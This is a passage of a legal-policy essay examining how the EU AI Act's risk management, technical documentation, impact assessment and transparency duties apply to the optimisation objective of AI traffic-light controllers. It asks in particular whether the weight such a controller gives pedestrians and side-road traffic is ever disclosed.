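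A 34-second wait for drivers on a side road endangers nobody, so the provider can leave it out of the risk file. A long wait at a pedestrian crossing can be dangerous, because some people lose patience and walk on red. A provider that takes the rule on under-18s seriously would look closely at a crossing outside a school. A walking phase that is too short for elderly people is also a safety risk, even if a camera counts them accurately.

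The duty therefore covers danger to pedestrians but not delay. A long wait at a red light, even if repeated every day, adds nothing to the risk file as long as the pedestrian keeps waiting. The Act also limits the duty to risks that better design or technical information could reasonably reduce, but this makes little difference here because changing the objective is a design change.

### A line in the technical documentation

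The Act deals with objectives most directly in its list of required contents for the technical documentation, which the European Commission's *Annex IV* reproduces. The provider must state which quantity the system optimises and explain what part each parameter plays. It must also explain the reasons for its main design choices and its assumptions about the people the system is meant to be used on. Other items on the list require the provider to describe potentially discriminatory impacts and explain why the performance metrics are appropriate.

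A useful entry for the hypothetical controller could be short: "The controller minimises total vehicle delay. Every vehicle has a weight of 1. Pedestrians are not counted." An engineer with the traffic counts could work out the waits from that. The designers of the campus controller in Charlotte divided the vehicle term by 8 and the pedestrian term by 10, so a full entry for it would include both numbers and the reason for choosing them.

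The annex does not specify how much detail is enough, so a provider might try to give only "traffic efficiency" as the objective. The provider must describe trade-offs between technical solutions for complying with the Act, such as accepting lower accuracy for better security, but it does not have to describe trade-offs between roads or report the average wait on each one. Small and medium-sized companies may give the information in a simplified form.

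The annex requires a provider to describe its choice of objective, but does not prohibit one that leaves out pedestrians. A provider could therefore comply fully without changing how long anyone waits.

### An impact assessment that exempts roads

Article 27 comes closest to requiring a check of an objective's scope. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights. They must list the groups of people likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to each group, and the arrangements for complaints. The groups are not limited to the system's users, so they would include residents and pedestrians.

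The European Commission's *Article 27* confirms that the duty excludes systems for critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III), which includes road traffic. The 2026 amendment rewrote two other paragraphs of the article but kept this exemption. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them, but this right does not cover decisions made using critical infrastructure systems.

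A city can still carry out such an assessment voluntarily. The legal scholar Gill-Pedro argues that when a public authority chooses to do a broader or deeper assessment than Article 27 requires, its decision falls outside the scope of EU law. Providers could not then challenge that decision under internal market rules. If that is right, a city could require an assessment of who waits before it buys new traffic lights.

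### One controller, checked four ways

Suppose a company trains a controller to minimise vehicle delay at the hypothetical junction, where the detectors are exact, and sells the controller to a road authority that is a critical entity.

| Check | What it would reveal about side-road drivers | What it would reveal about pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Data, Article 10 | No fault, since the detectors count all of them | A gap, but only if the stated purpose includes them |
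| Risk management, Article 9 | Little, unless queues block emergency vehicles | Danger from crossing on red, especially for children |
| Documentation, Annex IV | That they have the same weight as other drivers, which explains their longer wait | That the objective leaves them out |
| Impact assessment, Article 27 (voluntary for roads) | That they are an affected group, and possibly their wait | The same, with the risks of harm and a way to complain |

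Of the three compulsory checks, only the documentation would show why traffic on the side road waits five times as long as traffic on the main road, and readers would have to work this out from the objective and the traffic counts. If the company gave the intended purpose as "to serve all road users", the data check would become much more demanding, and it too would reveal that pedestrians were missing. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer a narrow purpose.

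### Who may see the documents, and from when

For high-risk traffic systems, the provider checks its own compliance, and the Act does not require an outside body to inspect the product before it goes on sale. The provider must keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years.

| Document | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the objective, data and risk management | National authorities, and bodies that protect fundamental rights if they need it for their work |
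| Instructions for use | The city or road authority |
| Registration | A national register instead of the EU database |
| Impact assessment | The market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, receives the results, but none are due for roads |

Bodies that protect fundamental rights now have to request the documents through the market surveillance authority, and everyone involved must protect trade secrets. The city receives the instructions for use, which must cover the intended purpose, accuracy and known risks but need not state the objective or its weights. A city might therefore run a controller for years without learning how much weight it gives pedestrians, although a regulator could ask to see that weight.

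Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. But a long wait is not a breach, and the complainant cannot read the documents that might show a breach. The authority can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. It seems unlikely to use that power over 34 seconds of waiting on a side road.

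None of the four duties applies yet. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the European Parliament and Council, selling one unit before the December 2027 date also exempts later units of the same model. Most traffic lights belong to public authorities, so the 2030 deadline will apply to many of them.

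### A register that anyone can read

The Dutch Algorithm Register is open to the public and includes traffic lights whether or not they are high-risk under EU law. But South Holland's entry only refers to the framework that sets the priorities, and Amsterdam's has no impact assessment.

The Act requires detailed technical documentation that few people are allowed to read, while entries in the public register can be nearly blank. At little expense, cities could copy the lines about the objective and its weights from the documentation into the register, so that residents would know whom the traffic lights' objective counts. Trade secrecy is a weak objection, because a rival would gain little from learning that a bus counts as 40 people, and the search method and code could remain confidential.

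### Does this belong in AI law?

One can argue that AI law should not regulate objectives. An engineer who times the lights by hand to minimise vehicle delay makes drivers on the side road wait just as long as a trained controller does, so it would be odd to regulate only the controller. The amendment itself describes the Act's requirements as a response to risks inherent in AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy. Choosing cars over pedestrians is a political decision. Eindhoven already makes such decisions in a public document, and a product safety regulator has no mandate to make them.

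This argument is persuasive about who should decide, because elected councils can weigh punctual buses against quiet streets and answer for the result, while a Europe-wide rule on fair waiting would suit neither an Alpine village nor central Amsterdam. The Act's wording also makes a larger role for it unlikely. The Commission may add a high-risk use to Annex III only if it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Ordinary waiting would hardly qualify, even though the Commission also considers whether people can realistically opt out, and someone who lives beside a crossing cannot.

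However, a council can only use transport policy to govern an objective it knows about. The vendors of SCOOT and SCATS keep the exact workings secret, and a constant in a reward function can shift waiting time from drivers to pedestrians without any councillor voting on it. The duty to describe the objective is therefore useful even if no one assesses the objective under AI law, but only if the description reaches the city. Until the Act requires that, a city can require the description in the purchase contract, along with the average and longest wait on each road and crossing.
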